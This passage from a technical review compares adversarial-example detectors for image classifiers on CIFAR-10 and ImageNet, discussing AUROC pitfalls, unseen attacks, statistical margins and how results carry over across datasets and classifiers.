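|---|---|---|---|
| LID, PGD on CIFAR-10 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.916 | 0.896 |
| LID, BIM on CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues (ResNet) | 0.963 | 0.954 |
| LID, BIM on CIFAR-100 | Lee and colleagues (ResNet) | 0.969 | 0.558 |
| MD, BIM on CIFAR-100 | Lee and colleagues (ResNet) | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| MD, PGD on CIFAR-10 | Long and colleagues (VGG-19) | 0.995 | 0.298 |
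| KD with confidence, BIM on CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues (DenseNet) | 0.968 | 0.031 |
| Uncertainty, BIM on CIFAR-10 | Ma and colleagues | 0.973 | 0.027 |

The uncertainty score in the last row comes from running the classifier many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its predictions vary. Its AUROC of 0.027 means it separates the two kinds of image almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. FGSM images tend to have high uncertainty scores, so the detector learns to treat a high score as a sign of an adversarial image. Ma and colleagues ran BIM for a fixed 50 steps, which probably pushed the images far beyond the decision boundary, where the classifier's predictions vary less than they do for normal images.

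Fitting a detector to only one number per image determines little more than whether high or low values count as suspicious, so the two AUROCs in that row add up to 1. Long and colleagues found the same reversal for KD combined with uncertainty, which scored 0.979 on PGD after training on PGD and 0.027 after training on FGSM.

Zhang and colleagues report much smaller drops. LID loses at most 0.034 on any of their attacks. Most of those attacks follow the same gradient as FGSM, though, so they differ little from it despite being called "unseen".

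EPS-AD also needs this label, because its kernel was trained on FGSM and its l2 version. In a second comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained KD, LID and MD on only the same two attacks. This is fairer to EPS-AD than their main comparison, and EPS-AD still outperformed them.

EPS-AD's lead doesn't come entirely from training on attacks. EPS-N uses the same diffusion corrections without any attack examples, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.988 for every attack. On ImageNet, EPS-AD's AUROC was 0.18 higher than EPS-N's on the l2 version of FGSM, which EPS-AD was trained on, and 0.28 higher on the l2 version of BIM, which it was not trained on.

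Attack examples can also influence a detector through its settings. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) points out that supervised detectors often need known attacks both for training and for choosing settings. Even a detector described as needing no attack examples may have settings that were chosen using them, as A4D's captions were.

A very simple detector may have the best average on unseen attacks. In Long and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing trained on FGSM averaged an AUROC of 0.911 over five other attacks. Their own detector averaged 0.886, or 0.911 when they used only the part that uses the classifier's output.

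### Three ways to divide the attacks

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Hailemariam and colleagues (2026) report results under three training protocols. Their detector builds a graph of the parts of the classifier that respond to an image, then uses a second network trained to recognise the graphs of adversarial images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and a form of APGD), which use the classifier's gradient, and three black-box attacks (Square, SPSA and SIA), which don't need access to it.

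| Protocol | Training attacks | Test attacks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack | One attack | The same attack | 0.9945–0.9998 |
| Mixture | All six | Each of the six | 1.0000 |
| Transfer | The white-box attacks, or the black-box ones | The other three | 0.9978–1.0000 |

Only the transfer protocol tests detectors on unseen attacks. Ben Hmida and colleagues warn against treating the mixture results as evidence of performance on unseen attacks, since the training data contained every attack in the test.

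The high transfer scores come from an easy and probably small test. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, almost ten times the common budget of 8/255. The same-attack test used 200 clean and 200 adversarial images. The transfer test probably had only 30 of each, since the true-positive rates are all multiples of 1/30 and an AUROC of 0.9978 matches 898 of 900 clean-adversarial pairs ranked correctly. The detector scored higher on FGSM after training on black-box attacks (1.0000) than after training on FGSM itself (0.9945), but this difference means little with so few images.

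### Should failed attacks count?

Weak attacks produce many perturbed images that don't fool the classifier. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a DenseNet correctly classified 20% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 56% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. It correctly classified fewer than 1% of BIM images on each dataset.

Including perturbed images that don't fool the classifier can change which detector has the higher AUROC. Suppose 60 of 100 perturbed images fool the classifier. Detector A, which detects disturbed features inside the classifier, has an AUROC of 0.95 on those 60 and 0.60 on the other 40. Detector B, which detects noise in the image, has an AUROC of 0.88 on both groups. A has the higher AUROC if the test includes only the 60 that fool the classifier. If it includes all 100, A's AUROC is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81, which is lower than B's 0.88.

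In Zhang and colleagues' test of the attack-resistant WideResNet, KD's AUROC on FGSM at a budget of 4/255 was 0.602, compared with 0.921 for the ordinary classifier, while EPS-AD's stayed at 1.000. They suggest that images which rarely fool the classifier are poor training material for a detector. But they don't mention removing failed attacks, so KD may also have lost points for not flagging images that the classifier had labelled correctly. EPS-AD doesn't use the classifier, so its score doesn't depend on whether an attack worked.

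Whether failed attacks should count depends on what the detector is for. Missing one does no harm if the aim is to prevent wrong answers, but a detector meant to notice that someone is attacking the system should ideally catch failed attacks too.

Dropping the failures creates a different problem, because each attack then has its own test set. On SVHN, the DenseNet classified 96% of clean images correctly. Keeping only images that it classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it would leave about 40% of the FGSM images but about 96% of the BIM images. The remaining FGSM images come from the photographs that are easiest to make the classifier get wrong, and they may be easier or harder to detect than the rest. A difference between the FGSM and BIM columns could therefore come from the photographs as well as the attacks.

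A filtered test set also changes from one point to the next on a curve of AUROC against budget, because attacks with larger budgets fool the classifier on more images.

Detectors in the same column are still tested on the same images, as long as they protect the same classifier. LiBRe replaces the classifier with a fine-tuned version, and an image that fools the original may not fool the replacement.

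Researchers could report the share of images the filter kept, to show how serious the problem is. They could also compare attacks only on images where every attack succeeded, although this limits the test to the images that are easiest to attack. Results with and without the filter would show whether a detector responds specifically to successful attacks or to any perturbation.

### Which images belong on the clean side?

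The clean images can be the originals of the adversarial ones or different photographs. Zhang and colleagues used different photographs, while Long and colleagues used clean, noisy and adversarial versions of the same ones. Both designs should give about the same AUROC on average, because AUROC compares each clean image with each adversarial one, and almost all of these pairs involve two different photographs in either design. Using the same photographs usually makes the result more precise, because it removes chance differences in content between the clean and adversarial sets.

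When a detector needs training, a large network could learn to recognise the photograph instead of the attack if one version of it is in the training data and another is in the test data. Ma and colleagues avoided this by dividing the photographs before attacking them, and Ben Hmida and colleagues also kept every version of an input in the same part of the data.

Researchers must also choose whether to include clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Ma and colleagues discarded them, which removed about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test images because their classifier was 84.56% accurate. Detectors often score these images as more likely to be adversarial, since the classifier's confidence on them tends to be low. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 against correctly classified clean images but 0.5 against the misclassified ones, leaving out that 15% raises its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.95.

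A detector in use will receive clean images that the classifier gets wrong, so the lower number better reflects its real false-alarm rate. But the user may want those images flagged. A table could report them separately.

### Harmless noise and the low scores for EPS

Ma et al. and Long et al. also counted noisy images as non-adversarial. They added random noise of about the same size as the attack to clean photographs, and counted a false alarm whenever the detector flagged one of these noisy images. Classifiers should cope with ordinary noise, so a good detector should not flag it.

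In this test, the method of Zhang and colleagues did far worse than in their own paper. Long and colleagues call it EPS and tested it on CIFAR-10 with two classifiers, using a budget of 8/255 for the l-infinity attacks:

| Attack | EPS, VGG-19 | EPS, ResNet-50 | EPS-AD in Zhang and colleagues, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.768 | 0.664 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.762 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| CW | 0.905 | 0.797 | 1.000 |
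| AutoAttack | 0.839 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| DeepFool | 0.584 | 0.527 | – |
| Square | 0.512 | 0.503 | – |

The noisy images could explain much of the gap. If half of the non-adversarial images are clean and half are noisy, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each half. A detector that separates attacks perfectly from clean images but cannot tell them from noisy ones would score (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The VGG-19 results for FGSM and PGD are close to this value. This explanation would also fit the method, since a diffusion model learns to find noise of any origin.

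The explanation is less convincing for Square. If EPS scored perfectly against clean images, an average of 0.503 would require an AUROC of about 0.01 against noisy ones, meaning that EPS almost always rated noisy images as more suspicious than attacked ones. EPS may instead have simply failed on Square. Long and colleagues report only the combined AUROC, so it is impossible to tell from their table which happened.

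Their version of EPS also appears to be simpler than EPS-AD. Its AUROC on DeepFool was 0.5836 after training on DeepFool and 0.4164 after training on FGSM. These sum to exactly 1, as expected if the detector received one number per image and training determined only whether high or low values indicated an attack. EPS-AD instead uses a trained kernel to compare whole corrections. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against EPS-AD, but a good reason to test it on noisy images.

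In the table, Long and colleagues print a subscript beside each older detector's AUROC. The subscript is the AUROC after combining that detector with their own, DSS, though it could be mistaken for an error margin or a better run of the older detector. DSS repeatedly erases part of the image, has another network fill in the gaps, and measures how much the image and the classifier's output change. For FGSM with VGG-19, the EPS entry is 0.7682 with a subscript of 0.9662. DSS alone scored 0.9661, so adding EPS raised its AUROC by only 0.0001.

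Training the older detectors to ignore noise can also put them at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues trained KD, LID and MD this way but tested them only on clean and adversarial images, so ignoring noise could not raise their scores. EPS-AD's kernel only had to learn to tell clean images from adversarial ones, which is what the test measured.

### How much chance is in an AUROC?

A different random sample of test images would give a slightly different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used estimate of this variation in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ adversarial and n₀ clean images, the standard error SE satisfies

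SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁ · n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random adversarial images both score higher than the same random clean image, and Q₂ is the probability that one random adversarial image scores higher than two random clean images. The usual approximations are Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For A = 0.95 and 500 images on each side, Q₁ is 0.905, Q₂ is 0.926 and the standard error is 0.0071. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.014. These are the margins for other cases:

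| Images on each side | AUROC of 0.80 | AUROC of 0.95 | AUROC of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.113 | ±0.058 | ±0.026 |
| 100 | ±0.061 | ±0.031 | ±0.014 |
| 500 | ±0.027 | ±0.014 | ±0.006 |
| 5,000 | ±0.009 | ±0.004 | ±0.002 |

With 500 images per side, each image appears in 500 of the 250,000 pairs, so the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. The symmetrical margins are also only a rough guide when an AUROC is close to 1, because it cannot exceed 1.

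For two independent tests, the margin on the difference is about 1.4 times the margin on each AUROC. Two AUROCs near 0.95 from different papers, each with 500 images per side, should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone looks for a cause. Two detectors tested on the same images usually need a smaller gap, because an unusual sample tends to affect both. Drawing new samples from the test images with replacement many times, and recalculating both AUROCs each time, shows how often the order changes.

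Zhang and colleagues tested S-N, EPS-N and EPS-AD on 100 to 500 images and concluded that EPS-AD is robust to the size of the test set while the other two fluctuate. On CIFAR-10, S-N's AUROC ranged from 0.983 to 0.989. The margin of error at 100 images is about 0.02, so this range is no wider than chance would produce. EPS-AD's AUROC stayed within 0.001 of the maximum, so it had almost no room to vary.

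A standard deviation over repeated runs may not include the variation between samples of test images. Yun and colleagues give RT an AUROC of 0.854 on Square, with a standard deviation of 0.003 over five runs. If each run retrains the detector but uses the same test images, the 0.003 measures only the variation from training.

### Borrowed and untuned baselines

Researchers who propose a new detector usually know how to get the best out of it, and may spend less effort on the older ones. Long and colleagues took the settings of the seven older detectors from the original papers or code, but for DSS they chose how much of the image to erase by comparing AUROCs on the six attacks in their main tables.

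KD's AUROC can depend heavily on its bandwidth. Ma and colleagues searched for the best bandwidth on each dataset and chose 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10. KD's AUROC varied more with bandwidth than LID's did with the number of neighbours. The best bandwidth also depends on the scale of the classifier's features, so a value copied from another paper may not suit a new network.

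An older detector can score higher or lower when a later paper reruns it. On CIFAR-10, LID's AUROC on the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.989 in Ma and colleagues' paper but 0.80 to 0.82 in Lee and colleagues'. Its AUROC on FGSM rose from 0.82 in the first paper to at least 0.98 in the second. Changes in both directions are hard to explain by careless tuning alone.

The attack's settings may be part of the reason. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting that controls how far past the decision boundary it pushes an image. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID's performance depends on this setting.

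Some baseline results are copied from earlier reports rather than rerun. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced LNG in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*. Its results depend on which clean and adversarial examples they stored for comparison. According to the BEYOND project page, the LNG figures come from LNG's own report because its code isn't public. Yun and colleagues' table includes the same figures beside results from other experiments.

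Copying a published score can also make one measurement look like several. A reader who sees 0.736 for LID in two papers might think the second result confirms the first, when it was probably copied from it. It is safer to reproduce a baseline's published score on its original classifier and attack before testing the baseline on a new classifier or attack. If the score then drops, the new setting is the likely cause, and a mistake in running the baseline is much less likely.

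## Do results on CIFAR-10 carry over to ImageNet?

The best detector on CIFAR-10 often does well on ImageNet too, but the ranking of the other detectors changes, and a detector's AUROC on a single attack can rise or fall by 0.2. Researchers refit each detector for the new dataset, usually with new settings, so these comparisons test only whether the method carries over. Papers that test both datasets give the best evidence, because the authors and most of the code stay the same.

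### The two datasets side by side

Zhang and colleagues ran the same twelve attacks on both datasets with a budget of 4/255. In each cell, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 comes first and the AUROC on ImageNet second:

| Attack | KD | LID | MD | S-N | EPS-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.92 → 0.71 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| PGD | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
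| BIM | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.72 | 1.00 → 0.92 |
| CW | 0.83 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| MIM | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| DI-MIM | 0.85 → 0.74 | 0.86 → 0.77 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 0.98 |
| FGSM (l2) | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.82 |
| BIM (l2) | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.68 | 0.99 → 0.72 |
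| Average of all twelve | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.94 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 1.00 → 0.94 |

EPS-AD scored at least 0.999 on every attack on both datasets, so its first place survives the change.

KD's average AUROC is the same on both datasets because large changes on individual attacks cancel out. Its AUROC fell by 0.11 to 0.21 on three attacks (FGSM, its l2 version and DI-MIM) and rose on the other nine.

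S-N drops from third place among the six detectors on CIFAR-10 to last on ImageNet. It outscored KD and LID on all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet KD outscored it on nine and LID on ten. MD's lead over LID also mostly disappears. It was at least 0.027 for every attack on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the two are within about 0.02 of each other on every attack except DI-MIM. LID outscores KD on eleven of the twelve attacks on each dataset, though often by very little.

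Yun and colleagues also tested both datasets, using the same budgets on each (0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD). Their table includes DkNN, which checks whether the known images nearest to the input, as measured in the classifier's layers, have the label the classifier predicts.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 0.616 → 0.892 | 0.512 → 0.780 | 0.615 → 0.689 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.845 → 0.726 | 0.586 → 0.860 | 0.910 → 0.808 |
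| LNG, trained on the same attack | 0.999 → 0.995 | 0.914 → 0.984 | 0.897 → 0.861 |
| BEYOND | 0.989 → 0.976 | 0.993 → 0.963 | 0.992 → 0.955 |
| RT | 0.999 → 0.943 | 0.969 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0.922 |
| LT | 0.975 → 0.962 | 0.986 → 0.979 | 0.971 → 0.941 |
| RLT | 0.999 → 0.976 | at least 0.986 → 1.000 | at least 0.992 → 0.912 |

RT scores higher than BEYOND on FGSM and CW on CIFAR-10 and lower on PGD, but the order reverses for all three attacks on ImageNet. On FGSM, DkNN scores 0.23 below the detector by Hu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 but 0.17 above it on ImageNet. CW is harder to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for every detector in the table except DkNN. RLT is among the top two detectors on CW on CIFAR-10, but BEYOND and both of RLT's components score higher on ImageNet.

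Some of the figures for older detectors in this table probably come from earlier reports, so some rows may not use the same code throughout. The results for RT, LT and RLT don't have this problem.

### A comparison with the same classifier design

In both papers, the classifier changes along with the dataset. Zhang and colleagues switched from a WideResNet-28-10 to a ResNet-50, and Yun and colleagues switched from a ResNet-110 to a DenseNet-121. Many of the detectors use outputs from the classifier's layers, so the change of classifier could account for much of the change in their scores.

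*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) used a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its detector rounds every pixel value to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret key. It then compares the image's neighbours among other rounded images with its neighbours in the classifier's features. An attack should move the image far in the features but only slightly among the rounded images, and a small classifier is trained on attacked images to detect this mismatch.

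The tests included PGD, Square and four attacks that the other two papers did not use. Of those four, the patch attack replaces part of the picture with a pattern, AdvAD is designed to make very small changes, and PGN and BSR are designed to fool classifiers that the attacker cannot inspect.

| Detector | PGD | Square | Patch | AdvAD | PGN | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime rounding | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
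| EPS-AD | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| MD | 0.81 → 0.53 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.93 → 0.52 | 0.61 → 0.49 | 0.79 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.50 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.53 → 0.62 |

The top two detectors on CIFAR-10 keep their places on ImageNet, and their AUROC drops by at most 0.03. MD and feature squeezing swap places, with feature squeezing ahead on all six attacks on ImageNet after trailing MD on five of them on CIFAR-10.

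The swap may reflect this run of MD more than the datasets. On ImageNet, MD had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 for every attack, which means that it flagged every image, clean or adversarial. Its CIFAR-10 figures for Square are inconsistent. Its recall of 0.89 and precision of 0.88 imply that 89% of the adversarial images scored above the threshold and about 88% of the clean ones below it. At least 0.89 × 0.88, or 78%, of the adversarial-clean pairs are then in the right order, so the AUROC must be at least about 0.78. The reported AUROC of 0.55 therefore can't come from the same scores on the same images. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted MD on adversarial examples, measured an AUROC of 0.977 for PGD on ImageNet, so MD does not always fail on that dataset.

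Perturbation Forgery, which Wang and colleagues trained separately for each dataset, also does about equally well on both. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was above 0.99 regardless of which attack's noise was used in training. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it scored between 0.986 and 0.994 on eight attacks. Wang and colleagues compared it with the older detectors only on ImageNet100, where EPS-AD scored higher on six of the eight attacks, so we cannot tell from these results whether the detectors' ranking changes between datasets.

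### Why S-N fell

S-N's AUROC on BIM fell from 0.996 on CIFAR-10 to 0.721 on ImageNet. The change of classifier is unlikely to be the cause. S-N doesn't use the classifier to compute its score, so a different classifier can affect it only through the attacked images. With a second classifier on each dataset, its AUROC on BIM was similar, at 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.733 on ImageNet, where the second classifier was a transformer.

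The noise level given to the diffusion model doesn't explain the fall either. Zhang and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset by testing S-N on the l2 version of FGSM. The best level was 5 on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.989, and 20 on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.883. Keeping level 5 on ImageNet would have given only 0.717, so the tuning narrowed the gap between the datasets but didn't close it.

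That leaves the photographs and the diffusion model, which both changed with the dataset.

### Does image size matter?

A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose an attack has a small effect on every value, a detector's score adds up these effects, and clean images vary independently from one value to the next. The total effect is then 49 times as large on ImageNet, but the standard deviation of the clean scores is only √49, or 7, times as large. The attack therefore shifts the score by seven times as many standard deviations, so it should be much easier to detect.

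S-N, by contrast, does worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. If its scores for clean and adversarial images follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROCs on BIM imply that the two means are 3.8 standard deviations apart on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on ImageNet. This may be because clean photographs differ in sharpness and texture. These differences affect thousands of values at once, so the variation doesn't average out as it would if the values were independent.

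Kaul and colleagues prove a lower bound that seems to favour large images. With d pixel values, a budget of ε and features whose sensitivity is σ, the gap between clean and adversarial images in their measure of mismatch is at least of the order of

d · σ² · ε² − R²

where R is the radius of a clean image's neighbourhood among the rounded images. They point out that the first term grows with d. But their own bound on R grows with √d, so R² may grow just as fast, and the theorem doesn't establish that attacks on larger images are easier to detect. Their AUROCs can't settle the matter, because they were already 0.99 on CIFAR-10.

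The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues ran EPS-AD on ImageNet pictures of two sizes, using the l2 version of FGSM:

| Noise levels | 128 by 128 pixels | 224 by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| 20 | 0.750 | 0.992 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.939 | 0.993 |

It was easier to detect attacks on the larger images at every setting, and by a wide margin with 20 noise levels. This is evidence against the idea that larger images make ImageNet harder, but the comparison does not isolate size. The diffusion model was trained on 256 by 256 images, so the smaller ones were less like its training data, and shrinking an attacked image also averages away part of the perturbation.

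### Does the number of classes matter?

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of the number of classes. Lee and colleagues found that LID detected BIM about equally well on both datasets when its training data included BIM. When they trained it only on FGSM, its AUROC on BIM hardly changed for CIFAR-10 but fell close to chance for CIFAR-100.

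More classes therefore made no difference when LID had been trained on the attack, but may have made it much worse at detecting a new one. The two datasets also contain different photographs, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Either difference could have contributed to the drop.

The comparison between ImageNet100 and the full ImageNet is weaker for LiBRe, because the results come from different papers. On BIM, PGD, AutoAttack and Minimum-Margin, the AUROCs that Wang and colleagues report for ImageNet100 are within 0.013 of those that Zhang and colleagues report for the full dataset. But on MIM, the two papers report 0.873 and 0.948. Wang and colleagues also ran their attacks for ten steps instead of five, so this difference may have nothing to do with the number of classes.

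### Does the outside model matter?

Zhang and colleagues replaced EPS-AD's CIFAR-10 diffusion model with one trained on ImageNet and kept the CIFAR-10 test images and classifier. At a budget of 2/255, AUROC fell by at most 0.007 on any of the twelve attacks, and it rose by 0.016 on TIM. This experiment isolates the effect of the outside model better than any of the others isolate the effects they test. Both diffusion models were good, so it doesn't show what would happen with a poor one. It also doesn't cover S-N, whose fall on ImageNet could still come from its diffusion model.

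BEYOND may depend more on its outside model. Its AUROC on PGD on CIFAR-10 is 0.993 in the table by Yun and colleagues but only 0.72 in the results of Kaul and colleagues, who rebuilt the detector from its description and trained their own self-supervised encoder. The rest of the code and the classifier also differ, so the gap of 0.27 can't be attributed to the encoder alone. A detector can also fail to carry over for practical reasons. Kaul and colleagues left BEYOND out of their ImageNet tests because training an encoder on that dataset would have taken too many resources.

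### Are clean ImageNet images closer to a decision boundary?

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, cite theoretical work suggesting that clean images in high-dimensional spaces are probably close to a decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one label to another. They also observe that by 2019 defences had succeeded only on simple datasets with few classes. If ImageNet photographs are closer to a boundary than CIFAR-10 images, a detector that flags images close to a boundary would raise more false alarms on ImageNet.

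Yu and colleagues measured an image's closeness to a boundary by counting the gradient steps needed to push it into a randomly chosen wrong class. With a ResNet-101, 1,000 ImageNet photographs needed very few steps. Adversarial images made without knowledge of the detector needed about as few, so the count did not separate them from the clean ones. The change in the classifier's output after adding random noise separated the two groups perfectly. Closeness to a boundary therefore did not prevent detection by a different measure. These measurements cover only ImageNet, so they don't show whether its images are closer to a boundary than those of CIFAR-10.

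A closer boundary might also explain why KD improved on so many attacks. With the same budget, a repeated attack could push an ImageNet image further past the boundary, where its features might be easier to tell from those of clean images. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far their attacks pushed images past the boundary, so we can't use their results to test this idea.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by shrinking ImageNet pictures before the attack and training the same classifier design on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yun and colleagues have already done part of this by testing their assumption about a few large shifts on the same four classifier designs for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

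### When most scores are close to 1

Zhang and colleagues report 72 AUROCs for these six detectors on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, 37 of them are 0.99 or higher, compared with 18 on ImageNet. Scores this high cannot be used to rank detectors. With 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, a single adversarial image that scores below every clean one lowers the AUROC by 0.002, and S-N, EPS-N and EPS-AD differ by less than that on nine of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks.

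This saturation explains some of the apparent difference between the datasets. At 4/255, S-N looks almost perfect on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 1.000 on FGSM and 0.996 on BIM. At 2/255, these fall to 0.990 and 0.927, and on the l2 version of BIM S-N scores 0.856, slightly below KD's 0.868. S-N is therefore already weak on BIM on CIFAR-10, but the weakness doesn't show at the larger budget.

Detectors also differ more on ImageNet when the perturbation budget is smaller. MD and EPS-N both have an average AUROC of 0.94 over the twelve attacks at 4/255, but at 1/255 their averages fall to 0.81 and 0.61. EPS-AD still has the highest AUROC on every attack at 1/255, but its scores now vary by attack. It scores 0.998 on FGSM and 1.000 on the l2 version of FGSM, the two attacks used to train its kernel, and 0.955 on CW, which was not used in training. All three scores were 1.0000 at 4/255.

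Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.99 and still perform very differently at low false-positive rates. Suppose the first scores 1% of adversarial images below every clean image and the rest above every clean image. It can catch 99% of attacks with no false alarms. Suppose the second scores 1% of clean images above every adversarial image and the rest below every adversarial image. It catches no attacks until its threshold is low enough to flag that 1% of clean images, which means 10,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million clean images daily. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the true-positive rate would be 99% for the first detector and zero for the second.

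## Do results carry over to other classifiers, including transformers?

Detectors that don't use the classifier usually keep most of their AUROC when the classifier changes, while detectors that read its layers can lose 0.2 or more. The loss depends on which of these changes takes place:

- someone refits the detector for a new classifier and tests it on attacks against that classifier;
- someone moves a fitted detector to a new classifier without refitting it;
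- the classifier and the detector stay the same, but the attacker makes the adversarial images with a different classifier.

Most published tests involve refitting. The other two cases matter in practice because companies replace their classifiers and many attackers can't inspect the classifier they want to fool. These attackers create images using a substitute and hope the images also fool the target.

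### Images made with a different classifier

Zhang and colleagues tested this case on ImageNet. They fitted KD, LID, MD and LiBRe with a ResNet-50, then tested them on images from attacks on a ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same family. In each cell, the AUROC for attacks on the ResNet-50 comes first and the AUROC for attacks on the ResNet-101 second:

| Detector | PGD | BIM | CW | FGSM | DI-MIM | Average of twelve attacks |
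|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | 0.97 → 0.60 | 0.98 → 0.58 | 0.94 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.90 → 0.72 |
| LID | 0.98 → 0.76 | 0.98 → 0.77 | 0.95 → 0.77 | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.79 |
| MD | 0.98 → 0.77 | 0.98 → 0.77 | 0.96 → 0.77 | 0.88 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.94 → 0.79 |
| LiBRe | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.72 | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 0.84 |
| S-N | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
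| EPS-AD | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

S-N has the lowest average AUROC of the six detectors for attacks on the ResNet-50 and the second highest for attacks on the ResNet-101, although its scores hardly differ between the two.

An attack on the ResNet-101 follows that network's gradient to produce the noise that most disturbs its features. The ResNet-50 has learned different features, and the same noise disturbs them less or in other ways. KD, LID, MD and LiBRe rely only on the ResNet-50's features. S-N and EPS-AD use the image and a diffusion model, so a different source classifier affects them only if it changes what the noise looks like.

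The drops in AUROC also support the idea that KD, LID and MD do worst on FGSM and DI-MIM because these attacks fit their noise less closely to one network. Such noise should keep more of its effect on another network's layers. The three detectors lost between 0.14 and 0.40 on the nine attacks they had detected best, but on FGSM, its l2 version and DI-MIM, LID and MD lost at most 0.07 and KD improved.

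Failed attacks may explain part of the drop, but they can't explain all of it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the ResNet-101 images fool the ResNet-50, and an image that doesn't fool it may barely change its layers' activations. If the images that fool the ResNet-50 were as easy to detect as before and the rest looked clean, KD's drop on PGD would mean that 21% of the images fooled the ResNet-50, while MD's would mean that 57% did. Both detectors faced the same attack, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

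### Moving a fitted detector to a new classifier

A detector that uses features from a classifier's layers usually can't be applied to another classifier without refitting. The reconstruction networks in RLT take a fixed number of features from each layer, and another classifier may have more or fewer. Even if the numbers match, two networks that start from different random weights learn different features in a different order, so KD's stored features from one network are meaningless in the other. Yun and colleagues state that a new classifier needs its own choice of layers, newly trained reconstruction networks and a new threshold.

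Feature squeezing reads only the classifier's output, so a user can move it, but the old threshold may no longer fit. An experiment by Kaul and colleagues shows how badly this can go. They fitted detectors using attacks on a ResNet-18, then tested them on attacks on another network, FourierNet. They report precision and recall instead of AUROC, and with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images these determine the false-positive rate. The comparison figures come from a separate test on ResNet-18 attacks:

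| Detector and attack | TPR, ResNet-18 → FourierNet | FPR, ResNet-18 → FourierNet |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, CW | 90% → 91% | 10% → 44% |
| Feature squeezing, Square | 99% → 98% | 10% → 44% |
| Feature squeezing, patch | 89% → 89% | 10% → 44% |
| MD, CW | 51% → 17% | 8% → 8% |
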